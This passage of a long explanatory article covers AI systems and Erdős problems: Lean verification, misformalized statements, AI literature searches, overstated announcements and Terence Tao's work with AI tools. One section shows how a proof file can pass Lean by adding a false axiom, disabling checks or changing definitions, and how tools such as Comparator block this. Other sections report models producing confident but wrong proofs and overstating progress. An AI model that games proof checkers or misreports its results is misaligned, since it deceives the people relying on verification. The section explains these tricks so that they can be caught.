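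That rule came from Aristotle, which had repaired the gap while formalizing the proof. Van Doorn and colleagues noticed the gap only after Aristotle had finished. This worried and confused them, since they already had a complete formal proof, and they had to translate the Lean back into ordinary language to find out what had happened. So a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the English proof it came from is correct.

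### Added axioms and wrong statements

On 12 February 2026, Tao warned that a Lean proof may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system produced it without supervision from a Lean expert.

One danger is that the file adds axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean rejects an honest attempt to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, but it accepts these two lines:

`axiom trick : 2 + 2 = 5`

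`example : 2 + 2 = 5 := trick`

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and a fourth is easy to overlook in a thousand-line file. Lean also treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom. A submission can also run code that disables part of the checking, or change a definition so that the claim becomes trivially true.

Software can deal with these tricks. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it relies on match that copy and the proof uses no extra axioms. It also rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core checker.

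Comparator can't help if the trusted copy is wrong, and Tao's other warning was about subtle errors in the formal statement. He thought the risk was greatest when an AI system had also written the statement. Such errors are common even in careful work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the open collection of that name, reports that contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. Of these, 252 arose in the translation into Lean, 23 came from unstated conventions in the source, and 16 were mistakes in the source. The paper attributes only one of the 291, the misformalization of Problem 728, to faulty mathematics in the source.

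One of the translation errors concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so a system could have "proved" any claim about all such polynomials.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection. Its maintainers also run AlphaProof and similar systems on the statements, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations. An unexpectedly quick AI proof of an open problem therefore deserves suspicion.

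An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Only three of those were weaker than intended, an error that can produce a false success. The audit included no open problems, so the error rate for those may be different.

### Problem 124

Problem 124 shows what can go wrong even when the Lean proof is correct. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, with no power used twice.

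Erdős asked this in two obscure collections of problems in 1997. If each base's zeroth power, which is 1, is allowed, the answer is yes and is easy to prove. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Sums of the three 1s cover every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this range to 6, the 4 to 10, and the 7 to 17. The range keeps growing without gaps as long as each new power is at most one more than the total so far.

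If the next power is x, the smaller powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1. The next power is therefore never more than 1 greater than the sum of the smaller ones.

The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It doesn't allow the 1s and requires the bases to have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, you then can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the easy argument fails at the first step.

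In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 from Formal Conjectures, and it proved the easy version. On 30 November Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, reported that Aristotle had solved the problem "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied within an hour that before everyone went crazy, somebody who cared about Erdős problems needed to confirm that the statement was right.

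The Lean statement did contain an unintended assumption, but this was harmless because Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The bigger issue was which question the statement represented. About three hours after the first message, Bloom explained that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, but that the solution was at the level of a mathematics competition and appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it.

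The claim "Aristotle solved Problem 124" was therefore true of one version of the problem but misleading about the other. Lean could confirm the proof, but somebody who knew Erdős's papers had to explain which version it proved.

### First Proof

The First Proof test of February 2026 gives a better idea of how much work checking can be, though it included no Erdős problems. On 5 February, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from papers they had written but not yet released. They gave AI companies and anyone else about a week to prove them.

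In the organizers' trials, public models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Outside groups then built networks of models that checked one another's work for mistakes. These efforts solved only one more problem, which is further evidence that AI checking has limits.

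Many contestants had no idea whether their models' answers were right, so the organizers had to check them. Submissions had filled the organizers' inboxes by the Monday, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said verification was a problem because the models nearly always produce an answer. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who didn't help run the test, looked over many of the proofs in circulation and thought that a few might be correct but most were bogus.

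Even experts had trouble judging whether the proofs were correct. OpenAI initially thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, but by March that number had dropped to five. Google's Aletheia seemed to have six correct proofs, though experts disagreed about one of them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

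The mistakes are hard to find partly because they differ from the ones people make. Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial error deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, another organizer, said it almost seems that no human who knew what all the words meant could make such a mistake. Referees normally take fluent technical language as a sign that an author understands the subject, but they can't rely on that sign when a model wrote the proof.

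For a second round, between March and June, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to grade the 39 submissions. Each submission had two or three referees, so grading the ten problems took between 78 and 117 reviews. The best model got six or seven of the ten basically right, according to Scientific American. Testing another system would require a new round of grading.

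### How much of this can Lean take over?

*LeanMarathon* argues that a machine-checked formalization, rather than the written argument, should guarantee the correctness of a proof discovered by AI. The Lean file for Problem 650 has 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas, but a reader who trusts Lean can skip nearly all of it and check only that the five main theorems, and the definitions they use, mean what they should.

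People can also do that part in advance. Once they agree on a formal statement, a computer can check any number of proofs against it, whereas First Proof's referees had to read every submission. This has already worked for much bigger results than the Erdős problems of early 2026. When people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (a famous question about polynomials) and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry, formal proofs confirmed both against statements that were already in Formal Conjectures.

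Checking proofs in Lean works less well in areas where Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, couldn't be stated using Mathlib because it lacked definitions of the two quantities conjectured to be equal. Most Erdős problems are about numbers, sets and graphs, which Mathlib covers well. But a proof may depend on published theorems that nobody has formalized, and then a person or an AI system has to prove those in Lean too.

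A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having. Feng and colleagues say that non-mathematicians or formal verifiers can establish that a proof is correct, but that only expert mathematicians can accurately evaluate its significance. Someone also has to make the proof understandable. Van Doorn and his co-authors rewrote the proofs for Problem 650 by hand and cut their length roughly in half.

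A formal statement that experts had already vetted would help Price most. He could then run Aristotle on ChatGPT's proof to find out whether it was correct, without asking Barreto to find a mathematician. Otherwise, he would still need an expert, but that expert could read a few lines of Lean instead of a hundred pages of argument.

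## Who searched the literature, and what did each side miss?

A correct proof doesn't show that a problem was open, because somebody may have solved it years before. GPT-5 found old solutions that professional mathematicians had missed. People also found old solutions that AI had missed, often just after someone had announced an AI proof as new.

### What AI found

The searches began with Problem 339, which is about sets like the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Every positive whole number is the sum of at most four squares. Suppose that every large enough number is the sum of at most r members of some set. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether the sums of exactly r different members must then make up a positive share of all numbers. For the squares, r is 4, and one such sum is 30 = 1 + 4 + 9 + 16.

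The answer is yes, and a proof was already in print. But Erdős and Graham had asked the question among many others in a 100-page paper, and roughly 700 later works cite that paper. Visitors to Bloom's website had discussed the problem without finding the proof. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found the proof on the first attempt.

Sawhney and Sellke then had GPT-5 search the literature for every problem listed as open, nearly 700 in all. They describe the method in the report by Bubeck and colleagues. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution or partial progress even though the website called the problem open. They also used GPT-5 to filter the answers. They found published solutions to ten problems this way, including 339. They saw no invented references, although the model sometimes overstated partial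 progress.

Mathematicians usually search by following citations or guessing the right phrase. Neither works well if the author used different words or chose an unhelpful title. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 before he found that Szemerédi had solved it in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős". A model can start from the statement of the problem and read whole papers to see whether they answer it.

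Problem 515 asks about integrals involving entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that are smooth everywhere. The solution follows from a 1984 paper about a broader class, the subharmonic functions. Neither Erdős nor his problem appears in that paper, so a search for either would have missed it. GPT-5 also helped check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough to cover the problem.

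Problem 1043 is about polynomials f whose highest power of z has coefficient 1. The points in the plane where |f(z)| is at most 1 form a region, which casts a shadow on any straight line. For f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, and every shadow has length 2. The question is whether every such region has a shadow no longer than 2 on at least one line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, because some regions have shadows longer than 2.386 in every direction. He mentioned this only in a brief comment between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper omitted it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

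GPT-5's search was far from complete. In December, Google DeepMind's Aletheia found published solutions to five more problems (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105). Most of these problems were probably already on the website when GPT-5 went through it in October.

### "Found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems"

OpenAI staff announced the October finds on X. Sellke's post was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him as writing that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that these had "all been open for decades".

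"Finding a solution" can mean working one out or coming across an existing one. The Decoder criticized Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, for using this ambiguous phrase when he knew what GPT-5 had done. Weil's version couldn't mean that GPT-5 had only come across existing solutions, because it called the problems "previously unsolved". That was false, since people had already solved all ten.

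Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote: "This is embarrassing." Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was already impressive, with "no need to describe it as something it's not!"

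Weil, Bubeck and Sellke all helped write the November report, which puts the ten problems in a chapter called "Deep literature search". Problem 848, to which GPT-5 did contribute a new idea, is in a separate chapter on new results.

### What people found

Barreto made the opposite mistake at Christmas with Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He had a proof from a model but had missed the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman, which another user soon pointed out to him. "As someone who has fallen for this twice now, it's quite gut-wrenching," he wrote, according to Quanta Magazine. He asked everyone on the website to put more effort into searching the literature.

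Earlier in December, Aletheia had found the 1977 paper that GPT-5.2 missed, but Google DeepMind hadn't yet published the results. Feng and colleagues say that their team corrected the claim about GPT-5.2, so the user who replied to Barreto may have got the reference from Aletheia.

With Problem 397, two AI systems missed the same source. The problem uses the numbers "2m choose m", which also appeared in Problem 728. It asks whether only finitely many products of these numbers are equal to each other, if no m occurs twice. Here is one example:

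"4 choose 2" × "12 choose 6" × "98 choose 49" = "6 choose 3" × "8 choose 4" × "100 choose 50"

There are infinitely many examples like it. For any whole number a from 2 upwards, if c = 8a² + 8a + 1, then using a, 2a + 2 and c for m on the left gives the same product as using a + 1, 2a and c + 1 on the right. The example above has a = 2, so c = 49. You can check the formula with school algebra, although finding it takes some ingenuity.

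Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December, before Somani got the same one from GPT-5.2 Pro. No one noticed the matching question in China's 2012 olympiad selection test until afterwards. Feng and colleagues could have used Aletheia's logs to show that it came first, but they were content to cede priority. They concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality".

Feng and colleagues, who did the work on Problem 1089, report that Aletheia, which runs on Gemini, solved the problem itself, and that people on the team later found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had settled it 44 years earlier. The result is often described as a success for AI search, and Howlett wrote in Scientific American that Gemini had found the remark, but the team's account is more likely to be right.

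Aletheia itself found the old solutions for five of its nine rediscoveries. People found the other four, for Problems 397, 659, 935 and 1089, after Aletheia had produced its own proofs.

AI solutions to Erdős problems often turn out to be already known, which rarely happens with results that mathematicians publish. Feng and colleagues think this is because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when a human finds them. They think it highly plausible that people also found the remaining AI solutions years ago.

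### Problem 281

The hardest solution to find in the literature was the one to Problem 281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. The problem starts with a list of whole numbers. For each number n on the list, you choose a remainder and strike out all the whole numbers that leave that remainder when divided by n. For n = 2, you strike out either the odd numbers or the even ones.

If no two numbers on the list have a common factor, your choices don't affect how much is left. The 2007 paper *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* gives a product formula that shows why. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, the fraction left is always 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7, or about 23 percent.

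When numbers in the list share a common factor, the remainders you choose affect how many numbers are left. Suppose the list is 2, 4. If you choose remainder 0 both times, you strike out the even numbers, which already include the multiples of 4, so half of all numbers are left. If you choose remainder 0 for 2 and remainder 1 for 4, only a quarter are left.

Now take an infinite list that strikes out almost all numbers, leaving a set of density 0, whatever remainders you choose. Erdős and Graham asked whether there must be a single point in the list by which less than 1 percent of all numbers are left, whatever remainders you choose, and whether the same holds for every other small percentage.

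This is not obvious, even if every number has to disappear at some stage. For the list 4, 16, 64, and so on, we can choose the remainders so that the first step strikes out the number 1, the second step the number 2, the third step the number 3, and so on. Every positive whole number is eventually struck out, but the steps up to any given point strike out at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the numbers, so at least two-thirds are always left.

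This list isn't a counterexample to the problem, because if you choose remainder 0 every time, you strike out only the multiples of 4, and three-quarters of the numbers stay forever. But it shows how easily a proof can go wrong in moving between finitely many steps and infinitely many. Tao said GPT-5.2 Pro's method impressed him less than the fact that it had avoided such errors.

GPT-5.2 Pro used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. An ergodic argument for this problem can go roughly as follows:

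1. Suppose the answer is no. Then for some percentage, say 1 percent, there are choices of remainders that leave at least that much however far down the list you go.
2. Combine these bad choices into a random way of choosing remainders for the whole list. It treats all whole numbers alike, and each has at least a 1 percent chance of never being struck out.
3. An ergodic theorem then guarantees that at least one particular choice leaves 1 percent or more of all numbers forever. But every choice was supposed to leave density 0, so this is a contradiction.

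The older route combines two earlier results and doesn't involve probability. The British mathematician Claude Ambrose Rogers had proved that choosing remainder 0 every time strikes out the least, as in the example with 2 and 4. It is therefore enough to consider that choice, which strikes out the multiples of each number on the list. Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936 that when you strike out multiples and the numbers left at the end have density 0, the share left after k steps shrinks to 0 as k grows. This rules out the trouble in the example with 4, 16 and 64.

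A user of Bloom's website called KoishiChan combined these two results soon after Somani posted the AI proof. As Kucheriaviy (2026) explains, Rogers' theorem appears on three pages of a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who had learned it from Rogers. Tao couldn't find the theorem online, and thought this could explain why AI tools missed it.

Tao hadn't known about Rogers' theorem either, and the five experts who wrote the 2007 paper, including Pomerance, didn't know about it until a colleague told them. Even Erdős seems not to have connected it with his own 1936 theorem. Tao then wrote a blog post about Rogers' theorem, which led Kucheriaviy to work out which other number systems it holds in.

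Tao moved Problem 281 to the wiki's category for AI solutions with comparable earlier work, but noted that GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was "rather different" from the older one. The older proof depends on identifying the worst remainders, which an ergodic argument doesn't need to do, so the model probably wasn't repeating the solution KoishiChan found. But the problem had been within one step of a solution since 1966, even if nobody had taken that step.

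### Correct, new and independent

People often conflated three claims about an AI solution: that the proof is correct, that the problem was open, and that the model didn't draw on a known solution. The Decoder, for example, described Problem 281 as an open problem that AI had solved, but reported in the same paragraph that the proof differed from earlier proofs. Feng and colleagues list 281 in a table of autonomous solutions, but also write that the result was redundant with the literature.

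An expert can establish that a proof is correct, and so can anyone with Lean and a trustworthy formal statement. Finding an earlier solution doesn't affect a proof's correctness, so GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for Problem 281 remained correct after KoishiChan found one.

An old paper can prove that a problem had already been solved, but a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely that the problem was open, and how much more depends on who searched. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that KoishiChan, who had traced many earlier AI claims to old papers, found no earlier solution to that problem. This is fairly strong evidence, though Pomerance's work shows that the method wasn't new. After October, Bloom, Tao and others also began posting AI searches that had found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Such a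 search wouldn't have found Rogers' theorem if the model could read only what was online. Even people who aren't mathematicians can ask a model to search, but an expert in the right area may remember a paper that no search finds.

It is harder still to show that a model didn't draw on a known solution. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to make sure it hadn't taken its rediscovered solutions directly from the old papers. But it might have learned them in training, either from those papers or from another source. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", because the model can reproduce somebody's work without attribution. Only a model's developer can search all its training data, and even the developer could easily miss a solution worded differently or written in another language.

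This happened to Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, unrelated to Erdős, that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his.

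GPT-5 Pro solved the problem when first asked to, without mentioning a source. When somebody later asked it in a fresh chat whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. Price banned internet searches in his prompt for Problem 1196, so somebody else had to look for earlier work.

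## What did Terence Tao solve with AI, and what did he only judge?

Tao solved some problems with the help of AI, but not the ones that attracted attention in January 2026. A reader could easily think he did, because his name appears in so many reports about AI and the Erdős problems. People often relied on him to judge whether an AI proof was new and how much of it came from the AI. Scientific American calls him "a prominent scorekeeper for AI's push into his field".

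### Tao as judge

Tao assessed the AI solutions to Problems 728 and 281 and told a wide audience about them, but he didn't prompt the models that produced them. For Problem 1196, he said experts had missed the proof because of "some kind of mental block", and he later helped write the paper.

In a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Tao called AI's successes on the Erdős problems "cheap wins". This fits the selection effect he had described in January, with AI solving easy, obscure problems.

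Tao's opinion of the models has changed as they have improved. In September 2024 he compared OpenAI's o1 to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that 2025 was the year AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao described problems with the evidence about AI and research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize four of his complaints: unreported failures, unclear human guidance, undisclosed computing costs, and doubt about how much of a solution was already in the literature.

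Tao worked with Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve and appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. But his judgments of AI results haven't always been flattering. He described some as "cheap wins", and he moved Problem 281 to a less impressive category when somebody found an older proof.

### The supposed announcement of February 2026

The public record doesn't support one story, in which Tao announced in February 2026 that he had solved an open problem with an experimental AI. TagTeam, a Harvard service that archives blog feeds, lists three posts on Tao's blog that month. Their titles concern a search for a deputy director at a mathematics institute, "Six Math Essentials", and an industrial short course on generative AI.

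Press coverage from that month doesn't mention such a solution either. Howlett names Tao only as the person who started the wiki. On 26 February, the Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026) reported his view that the problems AI systems had solved were "easier" ones. Tao also posts on Mastodon and gives many interviews, so he may have mentioned a solution there, but there is no good basis for naming a problem or a system.

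### Ten minutes of Gemini, half an hour of Tao

The evidence for what Tao did in November 2025 is much better. Van Doorn's argument about Problem 367 depended on an identity he hadn't proved. Tao gave the identity to Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in about ten minutes. He then spent about half an hour making the proof more elementary, according to his own account, quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

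Boris Alexeev completed the Lean version with Aristotle in two to three hours. He wrote the final statement by hand so that the AI couldn't exploit a mistake in it. The main idea was van Doorn's. Tao could probably have proved the identity without Gemini, but using it saved him time.

### Problem 1026

Problem 1026, solved in December 2025, involved more people and more AI systems. It grew out of a theorem by Erdős and George Szekeres that from any list of k² + 1 different numbers, you can pick k + 1 that, kept in order, only rise or only fall. In 1975 Erdős asked about the largest sum you can get from such a selection, but he didn't say what kind of answer he wanted.

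In September 2025 Desmond Weisenberg, a visitor to Bloom's website, suggested a precise version, which Tao later described as a game. Alice divides some coins into n piles and arranges the piles in a row. Bob may take any piles whose sizes never fall from left to right, or any whose sizes never rise. The problem is to find what share of the coins Bob can be sure of getting.

With three piles, Bob can always take the two largest, which gives him at least two-thirds. Alice can keep him close to that with piles of 34, 32 and 34, because he can't take all three. With four piles, she can use 250, 249, 251 and 250, which limits him to 501 coins out of 1,000.

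Stijn Cambie calculated Bob's share for up to nine piles:

1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/2, 3/7, 2/5, 3/8, 1/3

The shares for one, four and nine piles are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so Cambie conjectured that the share for k² piles is always 1/k. On 7 December Alexeev gave this conjecture to Aristotle, which proved it in Lean. A daily.dev summary of Tao's blog post describes the proof as autonomous. KoishiChan soon found a simpler proof, which replaces each pile with many small ones and applies the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. People also found the result in a 2016 paper by Tidor, Wang and Yang through an ordinary search, after AI tools had missed the paper.

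Nobody yet had a formula for the numbers between the squares. The next day Tao had AlphaEvolve look for ways of dividing the coins into up to 16 piles that left Bob with as little as possible. The results were decimals very close to simple fractions. Tao worked out the fractions and rearranged them until he saw a pattern, which Alexeev turned into a neat formula. If n = k² + 2a + 1, where a is a whole number between −k and k, then Bob's share is k/(k² + a).

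For six piles, k = 3 and a = −2, so Bob's share is 3/7, or about 43 percent. Alice can come close to this with piles of 100, 99, 200, 98, 101 and 102. The most Bob can take is 100 + 101 + 102 = 303 out of 700.

Examples like this show only that Bob can't be sure of more than the formula gives. To show that he can always get that much, Lawrence Wu connected the game to another Erdős question, Problem 106, which is about packing squares into a larger square. The connection works as follows:

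1. For each pile, work out the most coins Bob can take in a rising selection that ends with that pile, and the most in a falling selection that ends with it.
2. Draw a square whose sides are as long as the pile is large. Use the rising total as the horizontal position of its top right corner, and the falling total as the vertical position.
3. Compare any two piles. If the later one is at least as large, Bob can add it to a rising selection that ends with the earlier one, so its square is completely to the right of the earlier square. If it is smaller, he can add it to a falling selection, so its square is completely above. Either way, the two squares don't overlap.

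All the squares therefore fit inside a box whose side is the most Bob can take. In the example with six piles, one large square and five small ones almost fill a box of side 303. The sides of the squares add up to the total number of coins, so any limit on the total side length of n squares in a box guarantees Bob a minimum share.

Comparing areas is enough to prove Cambie's conjecture, but the exact formula needs a sharper bound. Wu ran another AI literature search and found that Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro had proved the main case in a 2024 paper. An older argument by Iwan Praton covered the other cases. Tao gave all this to a language model, which put together a proof of the formula. He included a complete proof in his blog post of 8 December.

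Tao ran the experiment and found the pattern, but the proof relied on Wu's connection and the 2024 paper. Aristotle's contribution is hard to measure. Its theorem was already in print, but its proof also used a packing argument, and it got people working on the problem again. A participant in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, a discussion among Lean users started by Deleted User 968128 (2025), thought it had "triggered the cascade of ideas".

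Tao stressed the importance of having "a diverse set of people, literature, and tools". The contributors put everything together within 48 hours, and he thought one or two mathematicians with simpler tools might have needed weeks or months. His estimate is only a guess, and KoishiChan's quick proof suggests that the first part wasn't difficult once someone paid attention to it.

The same participant wanted Bloom to add to the website an AI system that would combine and cite everyone's contributions. Bloom declined because he wanted to "keep one small corner human", though visitors could use whatever AI tools they liked.

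### Lagrange interpolation

Tao's March 2026 paper is the best example of his own work with AI, because he did most of the mathematics and described what each tool contributed. He describes the work in *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants* (2026), on his blog What's new.

If you know the value of a quantity at n points, exactly one polynomial of degree less than n matches all the values. Finding it is called Lagrange interpolation. If the values are slightly wrong, the polynomial can be even more wrong between the points. For example, with points at −1, 0 and 1, an error of up to 0.01 in each value can become an error of 0.0125 at 0.5. The largest factor by which errors can grow on an interval is called the Lebesgue constant, which is 1.25 here.

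The Lebesgue constant can be very large if you choose the points badly. For the best choices on the interval from −1 to 1, it is within a bounded amount of (2/π) log n, and Erdős proved that no choice does better. He and Paul Turán then asked whether you could do better on a shorter interval inside [−1, 1], perhaps by accepting larger errors elsewhere. Erdős also asked about the average growth of errors over an interval, instead of the largest growth.

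Tao proved that you can't do better on a shorter interval, and that the average is at least about (4/π²) log n. Erdős and József Szabados had already proved such bounds with smaller constants in front of the logarithm, so the hard part was getting the best constants.

Tao proved the result about the largest error by adapting a classical inequality of Sergei Bernstein, which limits how steep a wave can be given its height and highest frequency. He developed an early version in conversations with two people, Sothanaphan and Aron Bhalla.

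The average took longer and involved AI. Tao first reduced it to a simpler "toy" problem about waves. Take a sum of sine and cosine waves that complete at most n cycles between 0 and 2π, and suppose that the sum P crosses zero 2n times. Tao wanted to show that the product of two quantities is always at least 8:

- the total area between P and the horizontal axis
- the sum of 1/steepness over all the places where P crosses zero

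For the single wave sin 2x, the area is 4 and the slope at each of the four crossings is 2 or −2. The second quantity is therefore 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the product is exactly 8. Adding a slower wave to get sin 2x + ½ sin x raises the area to 4.25 and the second quantity to about 2.13, so the product is about 9.07.

Experiments with AlphaEvolve suggested that the inequality was true and that single waves gave the smallest product, but they didn't show how to prove it. Tao then noticed that he could try to bound the two quantities separately. The paper says that experimenting with AlphaEvolve led him to this approach, but the blog post says only that he realized it "at some point", so it is unclear how much the experiments helped.

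Tao conjectured that the area is at least 4c, where c is the height of the fastest wave in P, the one with n cycles. He could prove this when P was close to a single wave, and AlphaEvolve's experiments suggested it was true in general. He didn't see how to prove the general case, so he gave it to ChatGPT Pro, which identified it as a known type of approximation problem and produced a proof.

The proof uses a square wave, which is 1 wherever the fastest wave is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. If you multiply P by the square wave, the area under the product can't be more than the area between P and the axis, because the square wave never exceeds 1 in size. The square wave is a sum of waves with n, 3n, 5n, ... cycles. The slower waves in P have fewer than n cycles, so they add nothing to the area under the product. The fastest wave contributes exactly 4c.

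Tao still needed to show that the second quantity is at least 2/c. AlphaEvolve's experiments again suggested that this was true, but ChatGPT's method didn't seem to apply, so he switched to pen and paper. The sum looked like one he could calculate with the residue theorem, which turns a sum over the zeros of a function into an integral around them. The integral shows that a closely related sum has size exactly 2/c. Its terms are the same size as those in Tao's sum, but they are complex numbers pointing in different directions and can partly cancel. Tao's sum is therefore at least 2/c, and multiplying the two bounds gives 4c × 2/c = 8.

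Finally, he had to get from the toy problem back to Erdős's question. He adapted ChatGPT's proof to a wider class of functions after "some further discussion", and finished the rest himself. He thinks AI tools could quite possibly have helped with the steps he did by hand. They were most useful to him for quickly checking that his approach was plausible and for recognizing the right technique for one part. He also used AI for literature review, proofreading and pictures, uses he now finds "almost mundane".

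### Tao's prompt and Price's prompt

A month later, Price got a proof for Problem 1196 from a single prompt that contained no mathematical ideas. Tao used ChatGPT in a similar way in his work on interpolation. Each gave the model a precise question, and it identified a technique that would work. Price copied his question from Bloom's website, while Tao arrived at his by simplifying Erdős's problem, splitting the simpler version in two and guessing the right bound for one half.

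The model may not have needed Tao's preparation. He didn't report giving it Erdős's original question, and a stronger model might have found its own route. This is hard to test now, because Tao's paper is public and a newer model may have learned the answer from it.

Alexeev got the first proof for Problem 1026 by giving Aristotle a conjecture and waiting. But the exact formula came out of a conversation, partly because nobody knew what to ask Aristotle to prove until Tao and Alexeev had found the pattern.

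### The case for conversation

Tao prefers AI tools that mathematicians can talk to over push-button systems that take a problem and return a finished proof. One reason is that models are weak at building on partial progress, which a person can make up for in a conversation. But a conversation works better when both sides learn from it, and Tao said in October 2024 that models, unlike graduate students, don't reliably learn from correction.

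He also has reasons that don't depend on how good the models are. The Rényi Institute reports his view that the next major breakthrough will come from thinkers working closely together rather than from a solitary genius. He worries that people who let AI think for them will get worse at thinking. He says that when food became abundant, people gained weight and had to start exercising, and that they may similarly need mental exercise soon. As a teacher, he often finds his students' prompts at least as interesting as the AI's answers.

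AI companies have promoted systems that experts direct as well as systems that work on their own. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe Google DeepMind's model as solving research problems "under direction from expert mathematicians and scientists". Google DeepMind had also run Aletheia on 700 problems without anyone guiding it through the proofs.

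Later results count heavily against the idea that difficult mathematics requires a conversation. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May was the first autonomous AI result that Litt found "exciting in itself". Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. The standard procedure behind most of OpenAI's October collection also leaves little room for the kind of help Tao gave ChatGPT in March.

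The most famous results are harder to interpret. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the $1 million Navier–Stokes problem. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov. But De Toffoli and Duede write in *After Math* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, that the announcement set off a debate about how much the people and the AI had each contributed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he presented in July. He also worked with Claude on his separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Both results may be successes for conversation with AI, depending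 on how much of the mathematics was Alpöge's.

Tao's practical argument was therefore much weaker by the autumn than in March. His other reasons have held up better, since even a model that needs no help with a proof can produce one that people don't understand. On 11 September he published a declaration on his blog, signed by 25 Fields medallists. The signatories argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using open problems to show off their models, because this sidelines understanding, clear explanation and proper attribution.

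## Who wrote up the results, and what did the writing add?

On 6 January 2026, the simplest proof for Problem 728 was a Lean file, which a computer could check but hardly anyone could read to learn why the theorem was true. Nat Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to rewrite it as ordinary mathematical prose.

### From Lean back to English

Sothanaphan and ChatGPT went through many drafts. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the words, but Sothanaphan rewrote significant parts, so none of ChatGPT's drafts is the final text. He also checked everything by hand, about as carefully as he would check his own work before sending it to a journal.

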